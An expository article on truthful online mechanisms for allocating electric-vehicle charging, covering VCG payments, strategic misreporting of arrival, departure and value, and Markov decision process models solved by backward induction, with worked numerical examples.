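# Truthful online mechanisms for allocating energy: Markov decision processes and Bayes-Nash equilibrium

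## Why is it hard to allocate energy honestly when users come and go?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for joint decisions when participants know things the decision-maker does not. In an auction, for example, the seller does not know what an item is worth to each bidder, and the rules for who wins and what they pay determine whether bidders have a reason to reveal it. Online mechanism design extends the subject to settings where participants arrive and leave over time, so the decision-maker has to act before knowing who will come later. ("Online" is the computer-science term for making decisions while input is still arriving, and does not refer to the internet.) Energy allocation fits this description well because capacity in any given hour is limited, and an hour when a charger stands idle cannot be recovered.

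In a simple example, the users are drivers at a charging site that can serve one car an hour. The operator receives reports from the drivers, decides each hour which car to charge, and collects payments. Each driver has a type, meaning the private facts that matter to the decision. In *Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007), a type is a triple (arrival, departure, value). A driver of type (1, 2, 100) arrives for hour 1, has to leave after hour 2, and values one hour of charging in either of them at 100. She gets no value from a second hour or from charging outside that window. The value can be much more complex than one number (a user might want two hours or none, or want energy less the later it comes), but one number is enough to show the difficulty.

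A user's utility is value minus payment. A driver who values a charge at 100 and pays 80 has a utility of 20, and one who leaves uncharged and pays nothing has a utility of zero. Users try to maximize their average utility. The operator aims for efficiency, which means the highest total value across all users. Payments don't affect this total because they only move money from users to the operator. They give users a reason to report truthfully, and without truthful reports the operator cannot tell which allocation is efficient.

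### When everyone is present at once

Suppose first that nobody comes or goes. The site has one hour available tonight, and three drivers want it. Alice values it at 100, Bob at 80 and Carol at 60. If the operator gives the hour away to whoever reports the highest value, all three will exaggerate. If the winner pays what she reported, Alice gains nothing by being honest, because she pays 100 for something worth 100 to her. She will therefore report less, and how much less depends on what she expects Bob to report.

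In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the economist William Vickrey proposed a solution in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Alice gets the hour and pays 80. Her report decides whether she wins, but the other bids set the price. If she had reported 90 or 500, she would still have paid 80. If she had reported 70, she would have lost a charge worth 20 more to her than its price. Bob loses when he is honest. He could win only by reporting more than 100, and he would then pay 100 for something he values at 80. Vickrey also pointed to a practical advantage: bidders need to work out only what the item is worth to them, not what the rest of the market will do.

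The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism carries the idea over to almost any decision in which money can change hands. The operator picks the allocation *a* with the highest total reported value, and charges each user *i* for the value that this user's presence costs the others:

pᵢ = V₋ᵢ − W₋ᵢ(a)

V₋ᵢ is the highest total value the others could get if user *i* were absent, and W₋ᵢ(a) is the total value they get under *a*. Suppose the site has two chargers free tonight instead of one, so Alice and Bob win. Without Alice, Bob and Carol would have charged, for a total of 140. With her there, the others get only Bob's 80, so Alice pays the difference, 60. Bob also pays 60, because the others would have had 160 without him and have 100 with him. More generally, Nisan notes in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that when k identical units go to users who want one each,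 every winner pays the (k+1)th highest report.

Honesty pays for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Subtract the payment from the user's true value:

vᵢ(a) − pᵢ = [vᵢ(a) + W₋ᵢ(a)] − V₋ᵢ

The bracket is the total value to everybody, and the last term does not depend on what user *i* reports. So the user and the operator both want the allocation with the highest total value, and a true report leads the operator to it.

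This covers only a user who lies alone. *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (Levin, 2009) gives an example that can be restated with chargers. A van driver needs both charger-hours and values the pair at 10, while two car drivers each want one hour and value it at 2. If everyone reports honestly, the van driver gets both hours. But if both car drivers report 9, they win, and each gains by paying 1 for an hour worth 2 to them, while total value falls from 10 to 4. Revenue can be low even without collusion. If the car drivers truly valued their hours at 9, they would still pay only 1 each, although the van driver would have paid up to 10 for the pair.

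### What "honest" is supposed to mean

The claim that a mechanism makes honesty worthwhile has a strong and a weak version. In the notation used here, θᵢ is user *i*'s true type, θ′ᵢ is a false report, θ₋ᵢ is everyone else's types, and ω is chance events, such as a cloud over the solar panels. The operator's decision rule is π, and the payment rule is p.

A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if

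vᵢ(θᵢ, π(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ, ω)) − pᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ, ω) ≥ vᵢ(θᵢ, π(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ, ω)) − pᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ, ω)

for every true type, every false report open to that type, every set of reports by the others and every ω. The left side is the user's utility from honesty and the right side the utility from lying; note that the true type θᵢ still sets the value on the right, because lying changes the allocation and not what it is worth. In words: honesty is a best report whatever the others report and whatever happens. The static Vickrey auction and the VCG mechanism both meet this standard. Computer scientists often call such mechanisms truthful or strategyproof.

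Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility puts an average on each side:

E[vᵢ(θᵢ, π(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ, ω)) − pᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ E[vᵢ(θᵢ, π(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ, ω)) − pᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ, ω)]

The average is taken over ω and the others' types, which they now report truthfully. So honesty is a user's best report in expectation, provided that the others are honest too. Everyone also has to know the correct probabilities, and know that everyone else knows them. The guarantee doesn't cover a driver who thinks the operator's forecast is wrong or who suspects that other drivers are lying. Parkes and Singh, in *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, state a slightly stronger condition suited to arrivals over time. Honesty has to be best for every possible set of earlier types, and the average is taken only over the types still to come.

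### Running the auction every hour

Holding a Vickrey auction every hour is an obvious way to allocate energy at a site where users come and go, but it can go wrong. In each auction, the waiting car with the highest report gets the hour and pays the second-highest report. Parkes shows the problem using three ice cream buyers, and the example applies equally to charging slots. Alice is of type (1, 2, 100) and Bob of type (1, 2, 80), so both are there for both hours. Carol, of type (2, 2, 60), arrives for hour 2.

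| Alice's report | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Alice's utility | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 100), honest | Alice pays 80 | Bob pays 60 | 20 | 140 |
| (1, 2, 61), low value | Bob pays 61 | Alice pays 60 | 40 | 121 |
| (2, 2, 80), an hour late | Bob pays 0 | Alice pays 60 | 40 | 60 |

Alice loses 20 by reporting honestly, because she can get the same charge for 60 by reporting a value of 61, or by waiting an hour to report and letting Bob take the first slot unopposed.

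The price of 80 is wrong because Alice does not keep Bob from charging; he charges an hour later. Carol is the driver who goes without because of Alice, and she loses 60. A VCG payment calculated with hindsight would therefore be 60, which is also the price Alice gets by lying. She cannot influence the price she faces in a single auction, but in a series she can choose which auction to win, and so which rivals to face.

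The lies don't reduce efficiency here, only the operator's revenue, because Alice and Bob both charge in every row of the table, for a total of 180. But Alice has to lie before she knows about Carol. If Carol turns out to value her hour at 90, the report of 61 leaves Alice without a charge, and the total is 170 instead of the 190 that honesty would have given. Waiting is also risky. If Alice waits and then reports her true 100 in hour 2, against a Carol whose value x is uncertain but never above 100, she gains 100 − x. Honesty would give her a certain 20, so waiting is better on average whenever she expects x to be below 80. But if Bob reasons the same way and waits too, nobody uses hour 1, and the total drops from 180 to 100. Drivers therefore have to predict each other's values and choices, when they should only have to consider their own charging needs.

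The repeated auction in the example is not truthful because drivers can wait and Alice wants only one of the two hours. If every driver had to leave after a single hour, later prices would be irrelevant to them and the auction would be truthful. Friedman and Parkes (2002), in *Pricing WiFi at Starbucks*, consider a café with m wireless channels, where each customer values every minute of connection equally and the café can disconnect and reconnect people at no cost. At each moment, the café can serve the m customers with the highest reports and charge each of them the (m+1)th highest report. Honesty is then a dominant strategy even though customers may stay for hours, because a minute online now doesn't make a later minute less valuable, as an hour of charging does for Alice. Electric cars that stay parked for much longer than they need to charge have both features of the example.

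Vickrey described part of this problem in 1961, though he assumed that all bidders are present from the start. When identical items are sold one after another, every sale except the last involves speculation, because a bidder may prefer to drop out and hope for a lower price later. For two items and N bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, he found that in equilibrium each bidder offers only (N − 2)/(N − 1) of their value for the first item, which is half when there are three bidders. If the bidders are alike except in their values, they all lower their bids by the same fraction, so those who value the items most still win and the average price is the same as in a simultaneous sale. If the bidders differ in other ways, the items can go to people who value them less.

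### Lies about time

In 2000, Ron Lavi and Noam Nisan's *Competitive analysis of incentive compatible on-line auctions* studied auctions in which bidders arrive at different times and the seller must decide on each bid as it comes in. The main application was computing resources, and a journal version followed (Lavi and Nisan, 2004). Their cleanest result is a truthful auction for a large number of identical items. As Friedman and Parkes remark, it mostly avoids the question of timing, because the seller has one fixed stock and the price only ever goes up, so nobody gains by waiting. This would not work for a site that has new capacity to allocate every hour, because a price that could never fall would eventually be too high for everyone.

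Friedman and Parkes studied how users choose when to announce their arrival. In their example, a café customer who finds the price of a connection too high can sit down with a coffee and wait to ask for one until others have left. Similarly, a driver can park and delay plugging in. Users can therefore misreport their arrival and departure times as well as how much they value a charge. Someone might claim an early departure to seem urgent, or a late one to seem flexible if flexible users pay less.

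Friedman and Parkes also noticed that a customer can claim to have arrived later than she did, but not earlier, because she can't report anything before she arrives. Parkes generalizes this by defining the limited misreports of a type θᵢ as the set C(θᵢ) of reports that a user of that type can make. This makes truthfulness easier to achieve, because a mechanism only has to discourage misreports in that set. If early-arrival misreports are impossible, a user with true window [a, d] can report any window [a′, d′] with a ≤ a′ ≤ d′. If late-departure misreports are also impossible, the reported window must lie inside the true one, so a ≤ a′ ≤ d′ ≤ d. In both cases the user can report any value.

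The assumption about arrival is reasonable for charging because nobody can plug in a car before it is there. But it depends on the operator taking reports only from cars on site, so it doesn't hold at a site that accepts bookings through an app. Friedman and Parkes rule out customers who phone ahead for the same reason.

False departure times are harder to prevent. A driver who must leave at noon can easily report a five o'clock departure, charge cheaply at eleven and drive off. Parkes suggests requiring users to stay for the whole period they reported, or withholding the benefit until that period ends. A computing centre, for example, can run a job early and release the result only at the stated deadline. Energy already in a battery is harder to withhold without locking the cable.

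Payments can also deter users from lying about how long they will stay. In one of Parkes's examples, adapted here to car charging, the operator wants to charge a car in hour 1 if its driver can stay for two hours, but refuse a driver who can stay for only one. Parkes chose this odd aim to make a theoretical point. Both drivers value the charge at 1. The operator takes a deposit of 3 at the start and returns 2.01 to a driver who is still there in hour 2. The patient driver pays 0.99 net and accepts, while the impatient driver would lose the full 3 and so has no reason to pretend. If drivers instead made only a single report on arrival, the operator would have to offer the patient driver a flat price of 0.99, and the impatient driver would lie to get it. The example therefore violates the revelation principle, the standard result that a designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms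 that ask users for their private information and make honesty optimal. Parkes restores the principle by having users send a "still here" signal in every period of their reported stay, much as a plugged-in car already does.

The operator also has more freedom in setting prices when users cannot tell certain lies. In a static truthful auction, the price a user faces for a given outcome cannot depend on the user's own report, but when misreports are limited, it can to some extent. Parkes describes a rule under which a user who arrives in hour 1 and can wait pays 20 for the slot in hour 2, while one who arrives only in hour 2 pays 30 for the same slot. This works only if users cannot claim to have arrived earlier than they did. Otherwise, a user who arrives in hour 2 and values the slot at 28 would claim to have arrived in hour 1 to get the lower price, and the rule would no longer be truthful.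 *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* attributes to Lavi and Nisan the result that, if users can misreport their times in any way, no strategyproof online auction can guarantee any fixed fraction of the value available with hindsight.

### With a forecast or without one

Even if every driver were honest, the operator would have to allocate energy in hour 1 without knowing who will arrive in hour 2. Parkes distinguishes two ways of dealing with this. A forecast-free design uses no probabilities and is judged by its competitive ratio, the worst-case factor by which the total value falls short of what an operator with perfect foresight could have achieved. It suits a site that opened last week. A forecast-based design uses a probabilistic model of arrivals, departures and values to seek the highest average total value. It suits a site with years of charging records and a steady clientele.

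The choice also affects which kind of honesty the operator can hope for. Friedman and Parkes (2003), in the short published version of their paper, warn that adding VCG payments to the decision rule with the best possible competitive ratio is not enough to make users honest. VCG payments give each user a stake in total value, so if the rule falls short of the maximum, a user may find a lie that moves the allocation closer to it and profit from telling it. A good worst-case ratio does not prevent this, because users care about what they can expect on average. Forecast-free designs therefore need other payments, based on the lowest value with which a user would still have won. With these payments, they can make honesty a dominant strategy.

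With a correct forecast, the operator can choose the rule with the highest expected total value, and no user can raise that expected value by lying if the others are honest. This gives a Bayes-Nash guarantee. A stronger one is not possible in general, because a forecast that is right about honest users will be wrong about users who lie. Parkes and Singh used this approach in 2003 on a problem they credit Friedman and Parkes with posing. They modeled the operator's task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty over time, and computed the payments from its solution.

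## How does the allocation problem become a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) has four parts: a set of states, the decisions available in each state, the probability of each possible next state, and a reward for each decision. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that helps predict the future. Parkes and Singh first put incentives aside by assuming that every user reports honestly and immediately, and work out which decisions then give the highest expected total value.

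In a simple example, a site can deliver one unit of energy in each of two hours, and each car wants one unit. Car A is there for both hours, and its driver values a charge at 6. Car B is there only in hour 1 and has a value of 4. Car C has a value of 10 and arrives with probability 1/2, for hour 2 only. In hour 1 the operator knows everything except whether C will come. Charging A first is a mistake, even though A has the higher value of the two cars present.

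### The four parts

The state in hour t is the full history up to that point:

hₜ = (θ₁, …, θₜ; k₁, …, kₜ₋₁)

Here θₜ stands for all the reports that arrive in hour t (the subscript now refers to an hour instead of a user), and kₜ is the operator's decision in that hour. Parkes adds to the state the chance events seen so far, such as how much power the solar panels have produced. In the example, the state in hour 1 consists of the reports from A and B. The state in hour 2 also includes the first decision and C's report, if there is one.

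K(hₜ) is the set of feasible decisions in state hₜ. It depends on the state because the operator can't charge a car that has left or use capacity it has promised to someone else. In hour 1 of the example, the operator can charge A, charge B or charge nobody. Parkes and Singh want the set to include stalling, which means putting off a decision about a user who has already arrived. For example, the operator stalls if it charges B while A waits.

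The transition probabilities, Prob(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ, kₜ), give the chance of each possible next state. Much of the next state is certain, because it is the old history with the latest decision added. *Deadline-Aware Electric Vehicles Charging with Distribution Transformer Overload Mitigation* (Reddy, 2026) separates the certain part from the uncertain part in a model of cars and homes that share a transformer. The next state there is a fixed function of the current state, the charging decision and new information, which consists of the cars that have just arrived and the homes' latest electricity use. In the A-B-C example, the only new information is whether C comes, so each decision in hour 1 leads to two possible states with probability 1/2 each.

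The reward from user *i* is the increase in that user's reported value:

Rᵢ(hₜ, kₜ) = vᵢ(k₁, …, kₜ) − vᵢ(k₁, …, kₜ₋₁)

Added up over the day, these increases equal the user's value for the whole sequence of decisions. A driver who values one hour of charging at 6 and two hours at 9 contributes 6 after the first hour and 3 after the second. A driver who values two hours at 9 but has no use for one hour contributes 0 after the first hour and 9 after the second. Fully electric cars often fit the second case. In *A Model-Based Online Mechanism with Pre-Commitment*, Stein, Gerding and colleagues (2012) give each car a required amount of energy for its next trip and a value of zero for anything less. An hour of charging can therefore be the right decision even if it earns no immediate reward.

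The total reward R(hₜ, kₜ) is the sum over all users. Engineers who build MDPs for charging sites often choose a different objective. Reddy's operator minimizes transformer wear plus a penalty for energy still missing when cars leave. The penalty weights represent each car's flexibility. Huang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *A Two-phase On-line Joint Scheduling for Welfare Maximization of Charging Station*, include the station's income from charging fees in the reward, although they call the total "social welfare". An operator could borrow the states and probabilities from either model, but an efficient mechanism needs the users' own values in the reward.

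### Working backwards from the last hour

A policy π names a decision for every state. Its value function V^π(hₜ) is the expected total reward from state hₜ to the end of the day. Rewards already earned don't count, since no later decision can change them. The optimal policy π* has the highest value in every state, and its value function V* satisfies

V*(hₜ) = max over k in K(hₜ) of [ R(hₜ, k) + Σ Prob(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ, k) · V*(hₜ₊₁) ]

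where the sum runs over all possible next states. In the last hour T there is no next state, so V*(h_T) is just the highest immediate reward. The optimal decision is the one that reaches the maximum:

π*(hₜ) = arg max over k in K(hₜ) of [ R(hₜ, k) + Σ Prob(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ, k) · V*(hₜ₊₁) ]

In the first formula, the V* on the right side is always for a later hour than the V* on the left. The operator can therefore start with the last hour, where the answer is obvious, and use those answers to solve the hour before, and so on back to the first hour. This is called backward induction. The operator never needs to randomize, because some policy with one fixed decision per state is always optimal.

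Hour 2 of the example has four possible situations:

| Uncharged cars in hour 2 | Best decision | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Charge C | 10 |
| C only | Charge C | 10 |
| A only | Charge A | 6 |
| None | None | 0 |

In hour 1 the operator compares three decisions:

- Charge A: 6 + ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 11
- Charge B: 4 + ½ · 10 + ½ · 6 = 12
- Charge nobody: 0 + ½ · 10 + ½ · 6 = 8

So the optimal policy charges B first and makes A wait, for a value of 12. This gives up 2 in hour 1 compared with charging A first, but A can still use hour 2 if C doesn't come. This happens half the time, and charging A is then worth 6, which adds 3 on average.

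The policy is optimal only on average. If C comes, charging B and then C gives 14, while charging A and then C would have given 16. If C stays away, charging B and then A gives 10, the best possible. An operator with perfect foresight would average 13, but reaching that average requires knowing in hour 1 whether C will come.

The operator can run the same calculation with one car removed. Without A, it charges B in hour 1 and C in hour 2 if C comes, for an expected total of 4 + 5 = 9. Without B, it charges A in hour 1, for 6 + 5 = 11, because leaving that hour empty would give only 8. A therefore adds 3 to the expected total and B adds 1, and the payments will be based on these differences.

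### Shrinking the state

Parkes and Singh note that the computation needed for backward induction grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP and the number of hours. But the MDP itself is enormous when every history is a separate state. If at most one car arrives each hour and a driver can make ten different reports, each hour has 11 possible cases, including no arrival. A day then has 11²⁴, or about 10²⁵, possible sequences of reports, before counting the operator's decisions.

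Most of this detail doesn't affect the best decision or its value. In the example, hour 2 can follow six different histories (three first decisions, with or without C), but the table has only four rows. Whether the operator charged B or nobody in hour 1, A is still waiting and B has gone, so the best decision and its value are the same. A summary that keeps everything relevant is called a sufficient statistic. Parkes and Singh mention the idea in a footnote but use full histories, which are simpler for proofs.

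A summary has to meet two conditions, which Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state for a more general problem in which the decision-maker sees the world only partially:

1. Given a decision, the summary gives the same expected reward as the full history would.
2. Given a decision, the summary gives the same probabilities for the *next* summary as the full history would.

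If both hold, the best policy based on the summary does as well as the best policy based on the full history. Sinha and Mahajan state the result for an endless process in which later rewards count for less, but the same backward argument works for a single day if the summary includes the time. They also warn that keeping only the last few observations can fail. If a charging site kept only the past three hours of reports, it would have no record of a car that had been parked since morning and still needed energy.

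The second condition can require the operator to keep information about cars that have left. If a busy morning usually means a busy afternoon, for example, the operator has to keep some record of how many cars came in the morning, even after they have all gone. The operator can safely delete its records of departed cars if past arrivals have no bearing on future ones.

In *Approximately Efficient Online Mechanism Design*, Parkes, Singh and Yanovsky worked out a compact state for the café with wireless channels, where a customer who gets a channel keeps it until they leave. The state contains the number of free channels in the current period and each of the next few, the number of waiting customers for each combination of value and remaining stay, and the time left until closing. In a small test with three possible values and three possible lengths of stay, this comes to 13 numbers (three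 for the channels, nine for the customers and one for the time). The count doesn't grow as customers come and go, because knowing who has left doesn't help predict who will come next.

### The state of a charging site

A charging site needs a similar list, with some additions for energy. One way to write it is

sₜ = (t, nₜ, cₜ, bₜ, fₜ)

| Part | Meaning | Change by the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| t | Hour of the day | Goes up by 1 |
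| nₜ(τ, e, v) | Number of cars with τ hours left, e units still needed and value v | τ falls by 1, e falls by the energy delivered, new cars join |
| cₜ | Capacity already committed, for this hour and each later one | New promises add to it |
| bₜ | Energy in the site's battery, if it has one | Rises or falls with use, minus losses |
| fₜ | Current solar and wind output, and the forecast | Changes at random |

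Most of the state describes the cars. Huang and colleagues list every charger separately, with the remaining energy need and parking time of the car plugged into it. *Definition and evaluation of model-free coordination of electrical vehicle charging* (Sadeghianpourhamami, Deleu and Develder, 2018) instead counts the cars in each cell of a grid, with the time until departure on one axis and the charging time still needed on the other. If a day is divided into two-hour slots, the grid is 12 by 12 regardless of the number of chargers. These counts are enough to flatten the site's total load while giving every car the charge it needs. An operator seeking an efficient allocation also has to know how much each driver values the charge, so it needs a separate grid for each level of value.

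The state needs to include committed capacity, cₜ, only when the operator makes promises that it cannot rearrange. The scheduler in *Press Start to Charge* (2026) gives each car an unbroken block of time slots on arrival, so its state is the number of blocks already assigned to each slot plus the details of the newest car. The state can omit earlier cars because the blocks contain everything about them that still matters. An operator that can interrupt charging at will can leave out cₜ, but it has to keep track of every unfinished car.

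fₜ should contain whatever helps to predict supply. Stein and colleagues assume that the operator knows future supply exactly, so fₜ only needs to contain the hour of the day. In *Large-scale Charging of Electric Vehicles* (2016), the cost of charging varies with wholesale prices and renewable output, and the scheduler can calculate the probabilities for the next period from the current cost alone. If a weather service's forecasts would improve those probabilities, the state must also include the latest forecast.

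The electricity bill can add further items to the state. *Online Decision-Making Under Uncertainty for Vehicle-to-Building Systems* (Sen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies buildings that pay for the energy they use and for their highest power draw in the billing period, usually a month. An operator that accounts for this bill has to track the highest draw so far and plan for the whole month instead of a day. Sen and colleagues point out that the number of possible states and actions grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

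Even a compact state can take an enormous number of values. In a 12-by-12 grid, 78 cells are for cars that still have time to finish, and up to 50 cars can fill them in about 10³⁶ ways. The number of possible decisions can also be very large. Sadeghianpourhamami and colleagues describe a site with 50 cars, five at each of ten levels of flexibility. The operator can charge from zero to five cars at each level, so a single state allows 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, decisions. A sufficient statistic makes small problems manageable. It also shrinks large ones, but real sites generally still have to settle for approximate solutions.

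### What the model takes for granted

Backward induction finds the best policy for the probabilities the operator puts in, whether or not they are correct. Let p be the probability that C arrives. Charging A first is worth 6 + 10p and charging B first is worth 10 + 4p, so the operator should charge B first when p is below 2/3 and A first when it is above. An error in the forecast changes who gets charged first only if it puts p on the wrong side of 2/3. If p is really 0.5, an operator that believes it is 0.6 still makes the right decision, but one that believes it is 0.9 charges A first and loses 1 in expected value.

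Parkes and Singh assume that types are independent draws from a known distribution. In practice the operator would have to estimate that distribution. Huang and colleagues, for example, suggest taking the distributions of parking times and energy needs from charging records. Independence is the more doubtful part of the assumption, because a concert or a cold morning can bring many similar drivers at once. The operator can account for this by adding the concert or the temperature to the state, but this makes the state larger.

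The model also assumes that the operator's decisions don't affect who arrives later. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general class of problems in which decisions affect only part of the state. Here, they affect which cars have received energy but not who arrives. Last year's arrivals therefore remain valid evidence of future arrivals even if the operator changes its policy. Parkes considers the assumption natural for truthful auctions, since the allocation gives later users no reason to change their reports.

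But drivers can respond to a site's decisions by going elsewhere. Suppose C's driver checks an app and comes only if no car is waiting. Charging B first then keeps C away and gives 4 + 6 = 10, so charging A first, which gives 11, becomes optimal. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' model, a higher posted price makes an arriving driver less likely to enter the station. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) studies a related problem in which each decision changes a state that affects later rewards and resource use. An MDP can handle such effects because its transition probabilities may depend on the decision, but the operator then has to know how drivers respond as well as how often they come.

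Finally, the operator plans as if every report were true. This assumption can fail even when nobody lies, because many sites don't know when a car will leave. Sen and colleagues let drivers give a range of departure times instead of an exact one. *Forecasting what Matters* (Gabriele, Pavirani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much departure information helps, using 120 simulated charging sessions based on records from a hospital car park. On average, a controller that knew the true departure times left 0.6% of the requested energy undelivered, compared with 7.3% for one with a conventional forecast and 14.7% for one with no departure information. The last two figures varied a lot between runs, but both were far above the first. Honest departure reports would therefore help an operator, even one with a reasonable forecast.

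Drivers may benefit from not giving them. Under the optimal policy, A gets a charge only if C stays away, so if charging is free, A's driver gets an average of 3 by being honest. If she claims that she has to leave after hour 1, the operator sees two cars that can't wait and charges A, which has the higher value. She then gets 6 for certain, and the expected total falls from 12 to 11.

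## Which payments make honest and immediate reporting an equilibrium?

A's driver gains 3 from that lie, while B's driver loses a charge worth 4. If A's driver had to bear B's loss, the lie would leave her 1 worse off, the same amount by which the expected total falls. Parkes and Singh define two payment rules that have this effect. The delayed VCG mechanism charges everyone at the end of the day, when the operator knows who came. The online VCG mechanism charges each user as soon as later arrivals can no longer change what that user gets, and uses the value function V* in place of what the operator doesn't yet know. The operator follows the optimal policy π* in both mechanisms, so they differ only in their payments.

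### Charging at the end of the day

The delayed payment of user *i* is

pᵢ = v′ᵢ − [S − S₋ᵢ]

Here v′ᵢ is the user's reported value for the energy received, and S is the total reported value of all users over the day. S₋ᵢ is the total that π* would have produced on the same day if user *i* had never reported. The bracket is therefore how much the user's presence added to the total, and it is a discount on the reported value.

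The payment can also be written as S₋ᵢ − (S − v′ᵢ), where S − v′ᵢ is the value that went to the other users. This has the same form as the static VCG payment, but in the static mechanism both amounts come from the best possible allocation. Here they come from a policy that had to decide without knowing the future, so its decisions can look wrong in hindsight.

In the A-B-C example, the operator needs these totals:

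| | Everyone | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C comes | 14 | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| C stays away | 10 | 4 | 6 | – |

If C comes, the operator charges B and then C, for a total value of 14. Without B, it would have charged A in hour 1 and C in hour 2, for a total value of 16. B's presence lowers the total by 2, so B's driver pays 4 + 2 = 6 for charging that she values at 4. If C stays away, B's presence raises the total from 6 to 10, and B's driver pays 4 − 4 = 0.

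A's driver pays nothing in either case. The policy gives hour 1 to B whether or not A is there, and hour 2 to C if C comes, so A's presence never reduces what the others get. C's driver pays 6, because without C, hour 2 would have gone to A.

On average, A's driver has a utility of 3 (half of 6) and B's driver has a utility of 1 (half of −2 plus half of 4). These are the amounts by which A and B raise the expected total. The operator collects 12 if C comes and nothing otherwise, an average of 6.

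### Why no lie can beat the optimal policy

The argument for honesty starts as it did for the static VCG mechanism, by subtracting the payment from the user's true value vᵢ:

vᵢ − pᵢ = [vᵢ + (S − v′ᵢ)] − S₋ᵢ

Again, the user's report cannot change the last term. Friedman and Parkes, who first proposed this kind of payment for online problems, note that the operator could replace S₋ᵢ with any other amount independent of the user's report. This would change the size of the bills but not the incentive to report honestly.

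If the others are honest, the bracket is the true total value of the day, so the user wants the operator to achieve the highest expected total. π* already achieves this when it has the right information. The total also includes value that others received before the user arrived, but no report can change that value.

Parkes and Singh turn this into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a user of type θᵢ could raise their expected utility by reporting θ′ᵢ instead. The lie must then lead the operator to decisions with a higher expected total than those that follow an honest report. But the operator could have obtained the same total from an honest user by using a policy π′ that copies π*, except that it treats a report of θᵢ in that state as θ′ᵢ. Then π′ would be better than π*, which is impossible because π* is optimal, so no lie is profitable.

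π′ has to keep treating the user as type θ′ᵢ for the rest of the day, because the false report stays in the history and can influence later decisions. Parkes and Singh's description of π′ as differing from π* only in the state in which the user arrives is therefore slightly too simple, but the contradiction is the same.

The proof also requires π′ to be a policy that the operator could have chosen. If the lie is to report an hour late, the operator has to ignore the car for an hour under π′, so the operator's decisions must include stalling. If the lie is to claim a later departure, the operator may have to hold capacity for a car that has already left, which is wasteful but possible. Parkes therefore states the result for any lie about departure, which a charging site would find hard to prevent in other ways, and assumes only that users cannot report before they arrive.

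Suppose A's driver tells the same lie as at the free charging site, claiming that she must leave after hour 1. The operator charges A first. If C comes, the total is 16 with A and would have been 14 without her, so the driver pays 6 − 2 = 4. If C stays away, the total is 6 with A and would have been 4 without her, so she again pays 4. Her utility is 2 in both cases, compared with an average of 3 if she is honest. The lie therefore lowers her expected utility by 1, the same amount by which it lowers the expected total.

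Exaggerating her value has the same result. If she reports 9, the operator compares 9 + 5 = 14 for charging A first with 4 + 5 + 4.5 = 13.5 for charging B first, and chooses A. The reported total is then 5 higher than it would have been without her, whether or not C comes. She pays 9 − 5 = 4 for a charge worth 6 to her, so her utility is 2.

If she had exaggerated but still reported less than 8, the operator would have charged B first and made A wait, just as if she had been honest. Her delayed payment would also have stayed at zero, because her report affects it only through the operator's decisions. Such a lie leaves her as well off as honesty, which is consistent with the theorem that no lie leaves her better off.

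### Charging once the allocation is settled

The delayed mechanism has an obvious practical drawback, which is that B's driver leaves after hour 1 without knowing whether her charge cost 0 or 6. The online VCG mechanism replaces the day's actual totals with expected ones:

pᵢ = v′ᵢ − [V*(h) − V*(h₋ᵢ)]

In this formula, h is the state in the hour when user *i* reports, including that report, and h₋ᵢ is the same state without the report. V*(h) and V*(h₋ᵢ) are the expected totals from that hour on, with and without the user. The bracket is again a discount, but now it is the amount the user is expected to add to the total. The operator calculates it once, when the user arrives, and never revises it, even if the day turns out differently.

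When a user arrives, the operator may not know v′ᵢ, because it may not yet have decided whether to charge the car. It therefore waits for the user's commitment period, which Parkes and colleagues define as the first period from which the user's total reported value is certain, whoever else may still arrive. This is hour 1 for B but hour 2 for A, because C could take the slot until then. The operator can collect the payment in that period or later, and Parkes has it do so in the hour when the user said they would leave.

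An honest user's reported value equals their true value, so the two cancel when the payment is subtracted:

vᵢ − pᵢ = V*(h) − V*(h₋ᵢ)

So an honest user's utility is fixed on arrival. A's driver knows then that she will end the day 12 − 9 = 3 better off than if she had not come, whether or not her car gets a charge. If it does, she pays 6 − 3 = 3. If C displaces her, her value is 0 and her payment is 0 − 3 = −3, so the operator pays her 3. B's discount is 12 − 11 = 1, so B's driver pays 3. When C arrives, A is still waiting. The expected total from that hour on is 10 with C and 6 without it, so C's discount is 4 and C's driver pays 10 − 4 = 6.

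The table compares the two mechanisms when everyone is honest.

| | Delayed, C comes | Delayed, C stays away | Online, C comes | Online, C stays away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays 0, utility 0 | pays 0, utility 6 | receives 3, utility 3 | pays 3, utility 3 |
| B | pays 6, utility −2 | pays 0, utility 4 | pays 3, utility 1 | pays 3, utility 1 |
| C | pays 6, utility 4 | – | pays 6, utility 4 | – |
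| Revenue | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Each driver's average utility is the same under both mechanisms, and so is the operator's average revenue of 6.

### Why waiting to report gains nothing

The online formula may reward users for waiting to report, a problem the delayed formula doesn't have. The discount depends on the state in the hour of the report, and the user chooses that hour. A driver might be able to park, watch the site and report when the discount is largest. Alice similarly saved money by waiting for a cheaper auction when the operator held a separate Vickrey auction every hour.

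Parkes and Singh rule this out by showing that, if the other users are honest, the online payment has the same expected value as the delayed payment for every report a user might make, true or false, prompt or late. The operator also makes the same decisions under both mechanisms, so any given report gives the user the same expected utility under either one. Honest reporting is optimal under delayed payments, so it is also optimal under online payments.

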